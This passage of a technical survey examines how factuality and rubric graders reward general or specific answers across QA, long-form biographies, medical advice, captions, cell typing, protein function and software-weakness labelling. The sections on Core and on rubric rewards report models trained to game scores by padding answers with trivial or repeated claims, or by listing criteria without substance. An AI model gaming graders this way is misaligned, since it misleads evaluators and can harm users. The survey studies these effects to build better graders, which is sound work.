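| Ministral 3 3B | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 0% → 62% | 1.00 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | 0% → 17% | 1.00 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 1% → 0% | 0.99 → 0.91 |

Before training, nearly all of Ministral's correct answers named the city. Afterwards, its correct answers received less credit on average than naming just the country would, and it gave no answer to most questions. Its overall score still improved, because it had been wrong more than half the time and each wrong answer lost a full point.

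Some of this caution was unnecessary. DRAG scored 16.6 on the same questions using samples from the untrained Ministral, compared with 4.8 after training. The samples therefore contained useful information that the trained model no longer gave. This comes close to specificity collapse, although the model also declined more often, which is a different kind of caution.

Requiring agreement of 16 out of 20 probably contributed. Under that rule, Ministral's training data had only 60 answers that named a city, compared with 463 that named a country or continent. The researchers did not retrain the models with a lower threshold.

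General answers also explain part of the improvement on GRANOLA questions about subjects left out of training, such as authors and spouses. Qwen's accuracy on these questions rose from 20% to 53%, but about 19% of its answers after training were correct and no more specific than an empty answer such as "was written by an author". Only 33% were correct and more informative than that, up from 20% before training.

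Gemma originally declined to answer about half of these questions, but after training it declined very few. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but many of its new answers were wrong.

A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. All 20 of Gemma's sampled answers gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, as did the trained model, but he was born in 1893. The method can remove details on which a model's answers vary, but it can't detect a mistake the model repeats every time.

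### Granuscore: measuring detail without a reference answer

Most of these measurements need a list of correct answers at each level of detail. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents a score that needs only the text. It measures how general the wording is, not whether the statement is true.

Granuscore uses a language model trained on WordNet to represent words as points in a space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. It measures each phrase's distance from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference concepts. A set of decision trees, trained on GRANOLA's levels, turns these measurements into a number. The score is this number's percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns, and a higher score means a more general phrase.

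Granuscore scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its meaningful phrases. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and replacing the city with "the United States" raises the score to 55. "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

Ellinger and colleagues first tested whether Granuscore could order GRANOLA answers by level of detail. It ordered 89.0% of pairs correctly when both answers belonged to the same question, and 83.8% when they came from different questions, where a pair might be "skateboarder" and "California". Ordering by word count was close to chance on both tests. The training and test answers came from the same collection, though, so the high scores partly show that Granuscore learned how that collection defines levels of detail.

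Ellinger and colleagues' other tests were less direct. As they expected, the introductions of scientific papers scored as more general than the related-work sections in 68.7% of comparisons. Granuscore also improved predictions of people's specificity ratings for sentences from reviews, tweets and news, compared with using sentence length alone. But the researchers did not ask people to judge granularity itself.

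The November 2026 paper tested Granuscore on full answers, and the results were much weaker. On 162 pairs of answers that people could put in order or call equal, Granuscore agreed with the human judgment 58% of the time, compared with 64% for word count alone. Combining the two raised agreement to 70%, and a language-model judge reached 75%. Granuscore seems better suited to comparing short phrases than full answers, where extra words can add detail that an average over phrases misses.

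Ellinger and colleagues also applied the score, on which lower means more specific, to answers from several open models on four sets of questions. Wrong answers were slightly more specific than correct ones, averaging 66.0 compared with 69.6. But the questions that the models got wrong probably called for more detail, because their reference answers were also much more specific, averaging 45.8 compared with 59.4 for the other questions. The results therefore don't show that too much detail caused the mistakes.

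### Why text models give more detail than image models

Of the explanations for a model's choice of detail, the wording of the question has the most experimental support. "When was she born?" is a request for a date, but "What is this?" is not a request for an aircraft's exact type. As described earlier, some vision–language models gave more specific answers when asked about a flower instead of an object, or when told to "be specific". Yona and colleagues found that PaLM 2 gave many more general answers when prompted to match its level of detail to its uncertainty. But wording isn't the whole explanation, since a similar prompt barely changed the date scores of three of the four models in the November 2026 study.

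Another possible cause is the way people usually write about a subject. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities that older models, including BERT and GPT-2, gave to two true answers, such as "Ontario" and "Canada" for Toronto's location. On average, the models gave the more specific answer a higher probability in only about 60% of cases.

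The models' preference for specific answers depended on the type of question. When the subject was hidden, as in "[blank] is located in", they favoured the more specific place in only 4–23% of cases, but the more specific occupation in 51–79%. Including the subject's name raised the range for places to 42–50%, so the subject also affects the choice. These results support the idea that models follow the usual level of detail for each kind of fact, but Huang, Chang and colleagues did not test it by changing the training text.

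Other explanations based on training text have less support, and they predict opposite effects. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that larger models favour specific answers because articles and news reports contain many specific facts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model may favour "United States" over a hospital's name because "Barack Obama" appears more often with the country than with the hospital. Angheben and colleagues suspect that common general words make image models vague. None of the three groups tested its explanation by measuring or changing the training text.

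Right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing, may make later models more specific, but it can't explain the results for Pythia, which was trained only to predict text. In Angheben and colleagues' experiments with pictures, rewarding only exact matches produced the most wrong answers, but none of the studies of text models made the same comparison.

Results from two related models suggest that the language model alone does not explain the generic answers. In Cohen and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5 for accuracy and 51.7 for informativeness on GRANOLA before any extra training, so most of its correct answers were at the most specific level. In Angheben and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5VL-7B, a vision–language model from the same series, mostly gave generic answers about cars and aircraft. The difference could come from the questions, the additional training on pictures or the difficulty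 of recognising an exact type by sight. To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask one model for the same facts at the same level of detail, once with a picture and once with a written description.

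## Long texts scored by their share of true claims

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Graders of long texts therefore usually check each claim separately and report the share that is true. A vague true claim raises this share as much as a specific one, so the score has the same weakness as giving full credit to any true label.

### Checking a text claim by claim

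Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used score of this kind, *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and checked each one against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT averaged 58.3%.

The score counts individual statements rather than whole sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. But it gives every statement the same weight, however little information the statement contains. It also leaves out refusals, and ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies. Min and colleagues warn that the score measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise it by writing less.

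SAFE, a similar method from 2024, checks claims with Google searches and also takes length into account. Its score, F1@K, is an F-score whose recall, according to *HalluLens* (2025), is based on the length people prefer. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target, K, and can't exceed 1. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in SAFE's tests, at 92.8%, but with a target of 64 claims its F1 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. SAFE's prompt also encourages length by asking for as many details and examples as possible, and *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to write accurate long answers, follows it in this.

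### How a biography can score higher by telling less

Suppose a model writes four sentences about Amelia Earhart, and the grader treats each as one claim:

- Earhart was an American aviator.
- She was born on 24 July 1897.
- She flew solo across the Atlantic in May 1932.
- She disappeared on 2 July 1936.

Only the last claim is false, because she disappeared in 1937. The table compares this text with three edited versions.

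| Version | Supported claims | Share supported | F1 with a target of 8 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.50 |
| First sentence only | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.22 |
| Decades instead of dates | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Original plus four empty claims | 7 of 8 | 88% | 0.88 |

Changing the dates to "the 1890s" and "the 1930s" removes one mistake but also two correct dates. The empty claims that Earhart was a person, existed, breathed and was famous give the reader almost no information and leave the mistake in place, yet they raise both scores. The length target penalizes the one-sentence version, but it rewards filler most.

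### Leaving empty claims out of the count

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that models can learn to exploit this weakness. They trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2 to write biographies that were either full of obvious facts or repeated easy facts in different words. They scored the biographies with and without Core, their method for choosing which claims to count.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
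|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's obvious facts scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. SAFE's way of checking claims also favored obvious facts. Mistral's score rose from 61.7% to 84.8% when it wrote nothing else.

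Core starts with a list of claims that are true of almost any subject, such as "is a person". A language model estimates how probable each claim in the text is, given a claim from the list. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of this probability, so an obvious claim has a weight close to zero. Core then selects the set of claims that has the highest total weight without any claim implying another, and the grader checks only those.

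Core also stops a model from gaining by listing guesses. If a text says that a coin landed on heads and that it landed on tails, one of the two claims is true, so the usual score is 50%. Core keeps the combined claim that the coin landed on both, which is false, so the text scores 0.

However, Core doesn't solve the problem with decades, because its weights only determine which claims are selected, and every selected claim counts equally. In the Earhart example, Core would drop the four empty claims and return the score to 75%. But it would keep "She was born in the 1890s", which is false of most people, so the version with decades would still score 100%.

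### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

Making a claim vaguer can be useful if the model really is unsure. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, extend their earlier method of climbing a hierarchy of labels to long texts. They call the new method Selective Abstraction:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
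3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each.
4. The program chooses the most specific version above the threshold.
5. The model combines the chosen claims into a readable text.

To measure the lost detail, Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same type a claim could describe. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. The information in "born in London" is

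1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844) = 0.39.

A claim's score is its information content, calculated as in the dog-and-cat example, divided by the maximum possible. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, while "is a person" scores 0. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information. The coverage of an edited text is the total information in its claims divided by the total for the original text.

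Coverage does not depend on whether a claim is true, so removing a false claim also lowers it. It has to be read together with risk, the share of claims that are not supported. A program based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, searched Wikipedia for support for each claim. On 500 claims that people had checked, about 92% of the claims it accepted were correct, and it accepted about 90% of the correct ones.

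A stricter confidence threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage at each threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. A lower curve is better because the text contains fewer errors at the same level of detail. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, which equals the average risk if the curve spans 0 to 100% coverage.

Goren and colleagues compared their method with deleting every claim below the threshold. They used the 183 FActScore biographies and 76 questions on other subjects from LongFact, the question set published with SAFE. The table gives the areas, multiplied by 100.

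| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, vaguer claims | LongFact, deleting | LongFact, vaguer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Making the claims vaguer reduced the area in all ten comparisons. The average improvement was 20.68% for biographies and 13.24% for LongFact, and the largest was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. The areas for the weaker models remained large, so their texts contained many errors even after the changes.

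Selective Abstraction improved the area by only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact over a simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim once instead of producing a series of versions. For gpt-oss-120b on biographies, Selective Abstraction was slightly worse. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting claims one at a time. Asking the model to revise its whole answer worked less well. At the same coverage, the risk was higher by an average of 11 percentage points on biographies and 4 on LongFact.

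The method can't correct a false claim that the model is confident about. It can also remove details that a reader needs, though people and language-model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals.

### A guarantee for the whole answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, aim for a stronger result, an answer with no false claims. Their method lets a user choose how often this must hold, such as in at least 80% of answers.

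The program first needs a calibration set of answers in which people have marked every claim as true or false. For each answer, it finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes this value as the highest confidence score of any claim that the correct answer doesn't support. The program sorts these values and chooses one high enough for the target. With 49 calibration answers and a target of 80%, it takes the 40th lowest, because (49 + 1) × 0.80 = 40. It then deletes every claim in new answers that scores below this threshold.

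The guarantee assumes that a new question comes from the same source as the 49 calibration questions. The value for its answer is then equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined order, so it has a 40-in-50 chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold. In that case, the program deletes every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the program may then have to delete most of the text. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no false claims.

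Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 biographies written by GPT-4. They scored each claim by how many of five other GPT-4 answers also contained it. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, while the texts kept around half of their claims. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Across repeated random splits of their small datasets, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

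The method can in theory use any series of increasingly general answers, but Mohri and Hashimoto only deleted claims. GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy said he was born on 30 July 1942 in Toronto, and the edited version left out both the date and the place. A vaguer claim might have kept the year or the country, if the model was confident enough of either.

Goren and colleagues adapted the calibration idea to vaguer claims. Their guarantee limits the average share of false claims instead of requiring that a text contain none. A ten-claim biography with one mistake has a risk of 10% under their measure, but counts as a complete failure under Mohri and Hashimoto's.

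### Checklists with a verdict for imprecise answers

None of these methods checks whether the original answer left out something important. A rubric, or checklist of what a good answer should contain, can do this. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about pictures, most of them taken with smart glasses. A question might ask what dish is in the picture and how to make it.

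A language model gives one of four verdicts for each item on the checklist. An answer that meets the item earns 1, and one that is right but imprecise, such as the correct genus without the species, earns 0.5. A missing item earns 0, and a contradiction costs 2. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of met, partially met, missing and contradicted items, the score is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

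GAMUT calculates this separately for essential, valuable and background items, then gives the three results weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

If the judge treats a wrong species as a contradiction, the earlier formula gives a retreat threshold of (0.5 + 2)/(1 + 2), or 83%, so a model scores better with the general answer unless it is at least that sure of the species. Contradictions also increase the denominator of the whole answer's score, which raises the threshold to about 86% on a long checklist where the rest of the answer scores 0.6.

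The results show the effect of the penalty. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer items than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45% compared with 52%) but scored slightly higher (53.1 compared with 51.8). It gave imprecise answers somewhat more often and contradicted 2.6% of the items, compared with 5.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7. It missed 29% of the items and contradicted 4%, so its omissions were much more common than its false statements.

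Adding empty claims doesn't raise the score in GAMUT, because they match nothing on the checklist. For the same reason, a false claim doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts an item, so a rubric is not a substitute for checking every claim.

### When easy points make up for an essential one

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. *GAMUT*'s weights limit how much background items can contribute, but a response can still substitute one item for another of the same weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how serious this problem can be in medical advice.

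The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that added up the weights of the criteria an answer met. They measured coverage as the score on detailed criteria for each question, and appropriateness as the score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. They also tried different ways of combining the same medical criteria.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
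|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of the criteria, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage rose by 5.5 points with the ordinary sum, but appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

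An experiment with the untrained model's answers helps to explain this. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, similar in size to the change of about one point from rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, because an answer got no credit for meeting an easy criterion unless it also met the others in that group. ProRubric, the researchers' method, rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It did slightly better, but appropriateness remained well below that of the untrained model. Answers could still gain credit by adding material across groups.

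With the ordinary sum, appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue, but it rose by 16 points in writing. A language model scored all of these tests, so the medical results do not directly measure harm to patients.

### Counting false and missing details separately

A single overall score worked fairly well in the medical experiment, where the judge had the full checklist, but badly for picture captions in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), where the judge had only general instructions. Training reduced false claims, but the captions became much shorter and left out more. On a separate test of captions, the score for counting objects fell from 44.1 before training to 31.1 after. The judge's instructions called for complete coverage and a penalty for needless hedging, but also for a heavier penalty on false claims than on omissions.

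*ClaimDiff-RL* instead has the judge list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then check each one against the picture. The reference caption can also be wrong. The judge labels each error by type and severity. False claims usually count as major, omissions as medium and style problems as minor. One version of the reward compares the weighted errors in the two captions, so changing the weights changes how cautious the model becomes.

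| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

A model might also avoid errors by writing "possibly red" or "red or orange". The judge counts this as an error if the picture clearly shows the colour, but accepts it if the picture is unclear. A separate penalty allows one hedge per 90 words and reduces the reward by about 10% for each extra one. With the middle set of weights, the penalty cut hedging phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words, with little change in false claims (1.60 to 1.52) or missing facts (0.76 to 0.80).

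These counts come from only 160 pictures, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference captions for training and judged the captions in training and testing. Human experts agreed with 87% of a sample of its labels. When GPT-5.2 judged the same captions, it agreed with Gemini less on how many facts were missing (a correlation of 0.33) than on how many claims were false (0.54).

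## Graders in cell typing, protein function and software security

The Cell Ontology, the Gene Ontology and the Common Weakness Enumeration are official hierarchies of cell types, protein functions and software flaws. Experts built them so that laboratories and companies would use the same names. Researchers now also use them to grade predictions, usually giving some credit for answers close to the reference. Small differences in the grading rules determine whether that credit favours guessing or vagueness. In all three fields, researchers have published much more about this incentive than about its effect on trained models.

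### Cell types: a near miss earns as much as a vague truth

Biologists who measure gene activity in single cells usually group similar cells into clusters and label each cluster with a cell type. In *Assessing GPT-4 for cell type annotation in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Hou and Ji (2024) gave GPT-4 the ten genes that best distinguished each cluster and asked for the cell type. They compared GPT-4's answers with the original researchers' labels in ten datasets from five species. Their software is called GPTCelltype, and later papers have reused its scoring rule.

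An answer scores 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a mismatch. In a full match, the answer has the same name or the same Cell Ontology term as the reference answer. In a partial match, the names differ, but their broad cell types are the same or one falls under the other, as "fibroblast" falls under "stromal cell".

Suppose the reference answer is "CD4+ T cell", a kind of T cell. The general answer "T cell" is true and earns 0.5. "CD8+ T cell" is false but also earns 0.5, because it has the same broad type. When a true parent and a wrong sibling earn the same, the retreat threshold is 0. If a model is certain that the cells are T cells but can't tell which of ten kinds they are, a random guess among the ten scores at least 0.5, the same as "T cell", and its expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

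The tie also makes the results harder to interpret. Hou and Ji found that GPT-4 fully matched major types, such as T cells, more often than subtypes, such as CD4 memory T cells. More than 75% of the subtypes had at least a partial match. Those partial matches could be cautious general answers or wrong subtypes, since both get the same score.

A model can lose credit for being specific when the reference answer is general. GPT-4 lost half a point on some cells that the original researchers had labelled "stromal cell", because it called them fibroblasts or osteoblasts. The gene data suggest that GPT-4's labels were better. Collagen genes typical of fibroblasts and osteoblasts were much more active in these cells than those typical of chondrocytes, another kind of stromal cell.

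To score well, a model therefore has to predict how much detail the human labeller gave. Let g be the chance that the reference answer is the general label, and q the model's confidence in the subtype. The general answer scores half a point more than the subtype when the reference is general, and half a point less when the reference is specific and the model has picked the right subtype. So the general answer scores better on average when g is larger than (1 − g)q, that is, when q is below g/(1 − g). If a quarter of the reference answers are general, this threshold is one third. If more than half are general, the general answer scores better on average even when the model is certain of the subtype.

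Whoever prepares the test can shift this threshold without changing the scoring rule. One of the ten datasets had labels at several levels of detail, and Hou and Ji used the level with the fewest cell types among those with more than ten. That choice makes it easier for a system that gives general answers to get full matches.

### How later papers changed the rule

In *Objectively Evaluating the Reliability of Cell Type Annotation Using LLM-Based Strategies*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024) adopted the score for LICT, a program that combines five language models. After LICT had the models check their answers against the gene data, 34.4% of its answers on blood cells were full matches and 7.5% were mismatches. The other 58.1% must have been partial matches, which gives an average score of about 0.63. The score would be the same whether the partial matches were all true general answers, which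 would make 92.5% of LICT's answers true, or all wrong siblings, which would make only 34.4% true.

LICT's combined score also overstates what the system can do without the reference answer, because Ye and colleagues combined the five models by selecting the answer closest to the human label for each cell type. Angheben and colleagues' best-of-64 results have the same problem.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also kept the original rule in *CellTypeAgent*. Their system asks a language model for three candidate cell types and uses a database of gene activity to choose among them. When the database alone labelled pericytes "mural cells", the paper describes this as a misclassification, although pericytes are a kind of mural cell. Half credit suits that answer, but naming the wrong kind of mural cell would get the same credit.

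Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *scHilda*, give 0.5 when the two labels "share a direct parent node or are sibling nodes", such as CD4+ and CD8+ T cells. Labels that share a direct parent are siblings, so the definition describes one case twice and leaves out the parent itself. They probably meant to include the parent, as the original score does, which would give a correct general answer the same mark as a wrong sibling. If they didn't, the wrong sibling would score higher. Their system first settles on a major cell type and then looks for the most specific subtype within it. That order suits the score, because once the major type is right, a wrong subtype can't lower the mark.

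Two other papers use nearly the same score, but they give half credit only if the answer is a parent or child of the reference term. *SCPILOT* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, as does *CellMaster* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which attributes it to GPTCelltype. A wrong sibling therefore earns nothing, which raises the retreat threshold from 0 to one half.

| Rule | True parent | Wrong sibling | When the parent scores better |
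|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Ji, Ye and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | Not specified | 0.5 | Never, if the parent earns 0.5 or less |
| Gao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 | When confidence within the parent is below 50% |

Identical answers can therefore get different scores, so averages from papers that use different versions of the rule are not comparable. Scores under the stricter rule also depend on how finely the ontology divides a branch. If the correct answer is "CD4+ T cell" and the ontology has "alpha-beta T cell" between it and "T cell", then "T cell" is two steps up and gets no credit.

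*SC-Arena*, another 2026 test, uses a language model as the grader. The grader is given the path from the root to the exact cell type and scores each answer from 0 to 5. The prompt allows a score of 3 for either an answer on that path or a biologically close type, so a correct general answer can again tie with a near miss.

Magre and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on 42 million human cells, introduced a hop-based F1 score, where a hop is one link in the hierarchy. Counting hops can break the tie between a parent of the reference answer, which is one hop away, and a wrong sibling, which is two. How quickly credit falls with each hop determines when a model gains by being general. If each hop removes the same amount of credit, the model scores better on average by giving the parent when its confidence in the specific answer is below one half. If each hop halves the credit, so that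 a parent earns 0.5 and a sibling 0.25, the threshold is one third.

None of these papers trained a language model on the agreement score, so they don't measure drift in either direction. The nearest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who had OpenAI's o1 label liver cells directly and with their own procedure, which makes the model reason in several rounds. The direct answers scored 0.560 and the longer procedure scored 0.518. In one important error, the longer procedure merged hepatocytes, the main liver cells, with hepatoblasts, the immature cells they develop from. The extra reasoning caused this error without any reward for vagueness.

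### Protein function: confidence at every level

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) is a recurring challenge in which teams predict what proteins do. The organisers wait for new laboratory results, then compare the predictions with the Gene Ontology terms that biologists assign from those results. A protein can have several functions, so the reference answer is usually a set of terms.

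Teams can answer at several levels of detail by giving each term a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, a team can give "hydrolase activity" 0.9 and the more specific "peptidase activity" 0.4. The scoring program in *CAFA-evaluator* (2023) adds all the ancestors of every predicted and reference term, up to the root. It then keeps the predicted terms above a confidence threshold and compares them with the reference terms. The headline result is usually the highest F-score across all thresholds.

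This format removes much of the incentive to omit specific terms. If a specific term has low confidence, a high threshold drops it but keeps ancestors with higher confidence. A model that must give a single label has to choose between the specific answer and a safer, more general one.

General terms can still make a weak predictor look good. Because the program adds ancestors, the root and a few common terms just below it appear in a large share of reference answers. CAFA's simplest baseline gives every protein the same list of terms, using each term's frequency in earlier data as the confidence. The terms at the top of that list are common and near the root, so they are often right.

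In *Information-theoretic evaluation of predicted ontological annotations* (2013), Clark and Radivojac weight each term by its information accretion, the information it adds to its parents. This is −log₂ of the probability that a protein has the term, given that it has all of the term's parents. The root adds nothing, and a term that nearly always accompanies its parents adds almost nothing.

They then calculate two quantities:

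- **Remaining uncertainty:** the total information accretion of the true terms that are missing from the prediction.
- **Misinformation:** the total information accretion of the predicted terms that are not true.

Suppose half of all proteins have catalytic activity, 40% of those are hydrolases, and a quarter of the hydrolases are peptidases. The three terms add 1.00, 1.32 and 2.00 bits, for a total of 4.32. The table shows the scores of five predictions for a peptidase. The false prediction names another kind of hydrolase that is as common as peptidases.

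| Prediction | F-score | Weighted F-score | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Misinformation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptidase activity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hydrolase activity | 0.86 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Catalytic activity | 0.67 | 0.38 | 3.32 | 0.00 |
| Root only | 0.40 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 0.00 |
| Another kind of hydrolase (false) | 0.75 | 0.54 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A baseline that predicts "catalytic activity" for every protein gets an F-score of 0.67 on this protein. The weighted F-score, which counts bits of information instead of terms, lowers that to 0.38 and gives no credit for the root term.

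The weights do not help true general answers, though. The false hydrolase still scores higher than "catalytic activity". For a choice between "hydrolase activity" and a specific kind, the retreat threshold falls from 43% to 35%, so the weighted score encourages more guessing. The change makes sense if the aim is to stop rewarding obvious terms, but it is a poor one if wrong details do serious harm.

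Remaining uncertainty and misinformation correspond to the missing and wrong detail in Jiang–Conrath distance. When each protein has one label in a tree, they add up to that distance, so the retreat threshold is again one half. CAFA's semantic distance, or S-score, usually squares their averages, adds the squares and takes the square root. The result is smaller than the sum when both are present, so a guess that risks both is worth making at lower confidence. If every protein were like the one in the example, the threshold would fall to 29%.

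Gaps in the reference data favor general predictions. A protein may lack a term because nobody has tested for that function, and a correct specific prediction then counts as misinformation until someone does the experiment. General terms are less likely to be missing, because evidence for any of their descendants is enough to establish them.

These calculations show what each measure favours, but they are not evidence that protein-function predictors have become more general over time. If training on one of these scores made a predictor vaguer, its remaining uncertainty would rise and its misinformation would fall.

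### Software weaknesses: a penalty for being general

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of software flaws maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. Its main levels, from general to specific, are pillars, classes, bases and variants. In its mapping guidance, MITRE asks people who report a vulnerability to choose a base or variant where they can. It discourages pillars and prohibits categories, which only group entries for convenience. The guidance therefore sets a minimum level of detail, which many of the graders described so far lack.

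In *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) explain why very general labels are little help. A programmer told that code has an SQL injection flaw (CWE-89) knows what to repair, but the pillar above it, "improper neutralisation" (CWE-707), gives almost no guidance. Their metric, ALPHA, therefore penalizes a general answer more per link than any other answer within the hierarchy.

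ALPHA multiplies the number of links between the answer and the reference answer by a factor for the type of error, and lower totals are better. The factor is 2.0 for an ancestor of the reference and 1.8 for a label on another branch. For an answer more specific than the reference, it ranges from 1.1 to 1.8 and is lower when the reference has many levels below it.

| Answer | Links | Factor | Penalty |
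|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | – | 0.0 |
| Parent | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong sibling | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Grandparent | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Label outside the hierarchy | 7 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

General answers can still be the best choice despite their higher factor. A wrong sibling is two links away, so its penalty is 3.6, while the parent's is 2.0. Suppose the model knows the parent is right and has confidence q in one of its children. Naming the child has an expected penalty of 3.6 × (1 − q), which is more than 2.0 whenever q is below 1 − 2.0/3.6, or about 44%.

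The threshold rises slightly if the parent might also be wrong. If the child has probability p and the parent has node probability P, the parent is better when p is below 0.50 − 0.056P. The threshold under plain path length is 0.50, so ALPHA's heavier penalty for general answers lowers it by less than six percentage points. The factor for ancestors would have to be 3.6 for a guess to be at least as good as the parent at any level of confidence.

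Adnan and Kuhn propose ALPHA as a training signal. They expect it to create a "specificity preference", so that a model unsure whether to name a weakness or its parent would choose the more specific one. Their proposed loss multiplies each label's probability by its penalty and adds the results. If a model has 40% confidence in the best child, the expected penalty is 2.16 for that child and 2.00 for the parent, so this part of the loss would move probability towards the parent, the opposite of what they expect. The full loss also includes ordinary cross-entropy, which might counteract this. They have not yet trained a model with the loss, so its effect is unknown.

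They did use ALPHA to test seven open language models and two conventional scanning tools. On 342 Python functions, the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had a total penalty of 574.7, or 1.68 per function. It could have reached that average by naming the parent 84% of the time or a wrong sibling 47% of the time, with exact answers otherwise. Like average path length, the total doesn't distinguish between these cases.

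ALPHA also appears to penalize a tool very heavily for reporting nothing. The scanning tool CodeQL had a total of 5,981.9 on the same functions, almost exactly 17.5 per function. Yet when CodeQL did report weaknesses, across both of the paper's test sets, the right one was among them 72.4% of the time. Training on this score would strongly push a model to answer every time, even if it could only name a pillar.

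The second test set had 121 functions with reference answers at all four levels, and the models were less consistent on it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the same answer in all three runs for 71.6% of the first set but 21.5% of the second. Adnan and Kuhn attribute this to the mixed levels and argue that it supports a heavier penalty for general answers. But the two sets also differ in their code and probably in difficulty, and disagreement between runs doesn't show that the answers were too general.

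### Training with full credit for the parent

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) trains a model with a different CWE rule. One of several rewards is +1 if the model names the reference weakness or its direct parent or child, and −1 otherwise. If the reference is "use after free" (CWE-416), the parent, "expired pointer dereference" (CWE-825), also earns +1. The sibling "double free" (CWE-415) earns −1, as do more distant ancestors such as CWE-119 and CWE-664.

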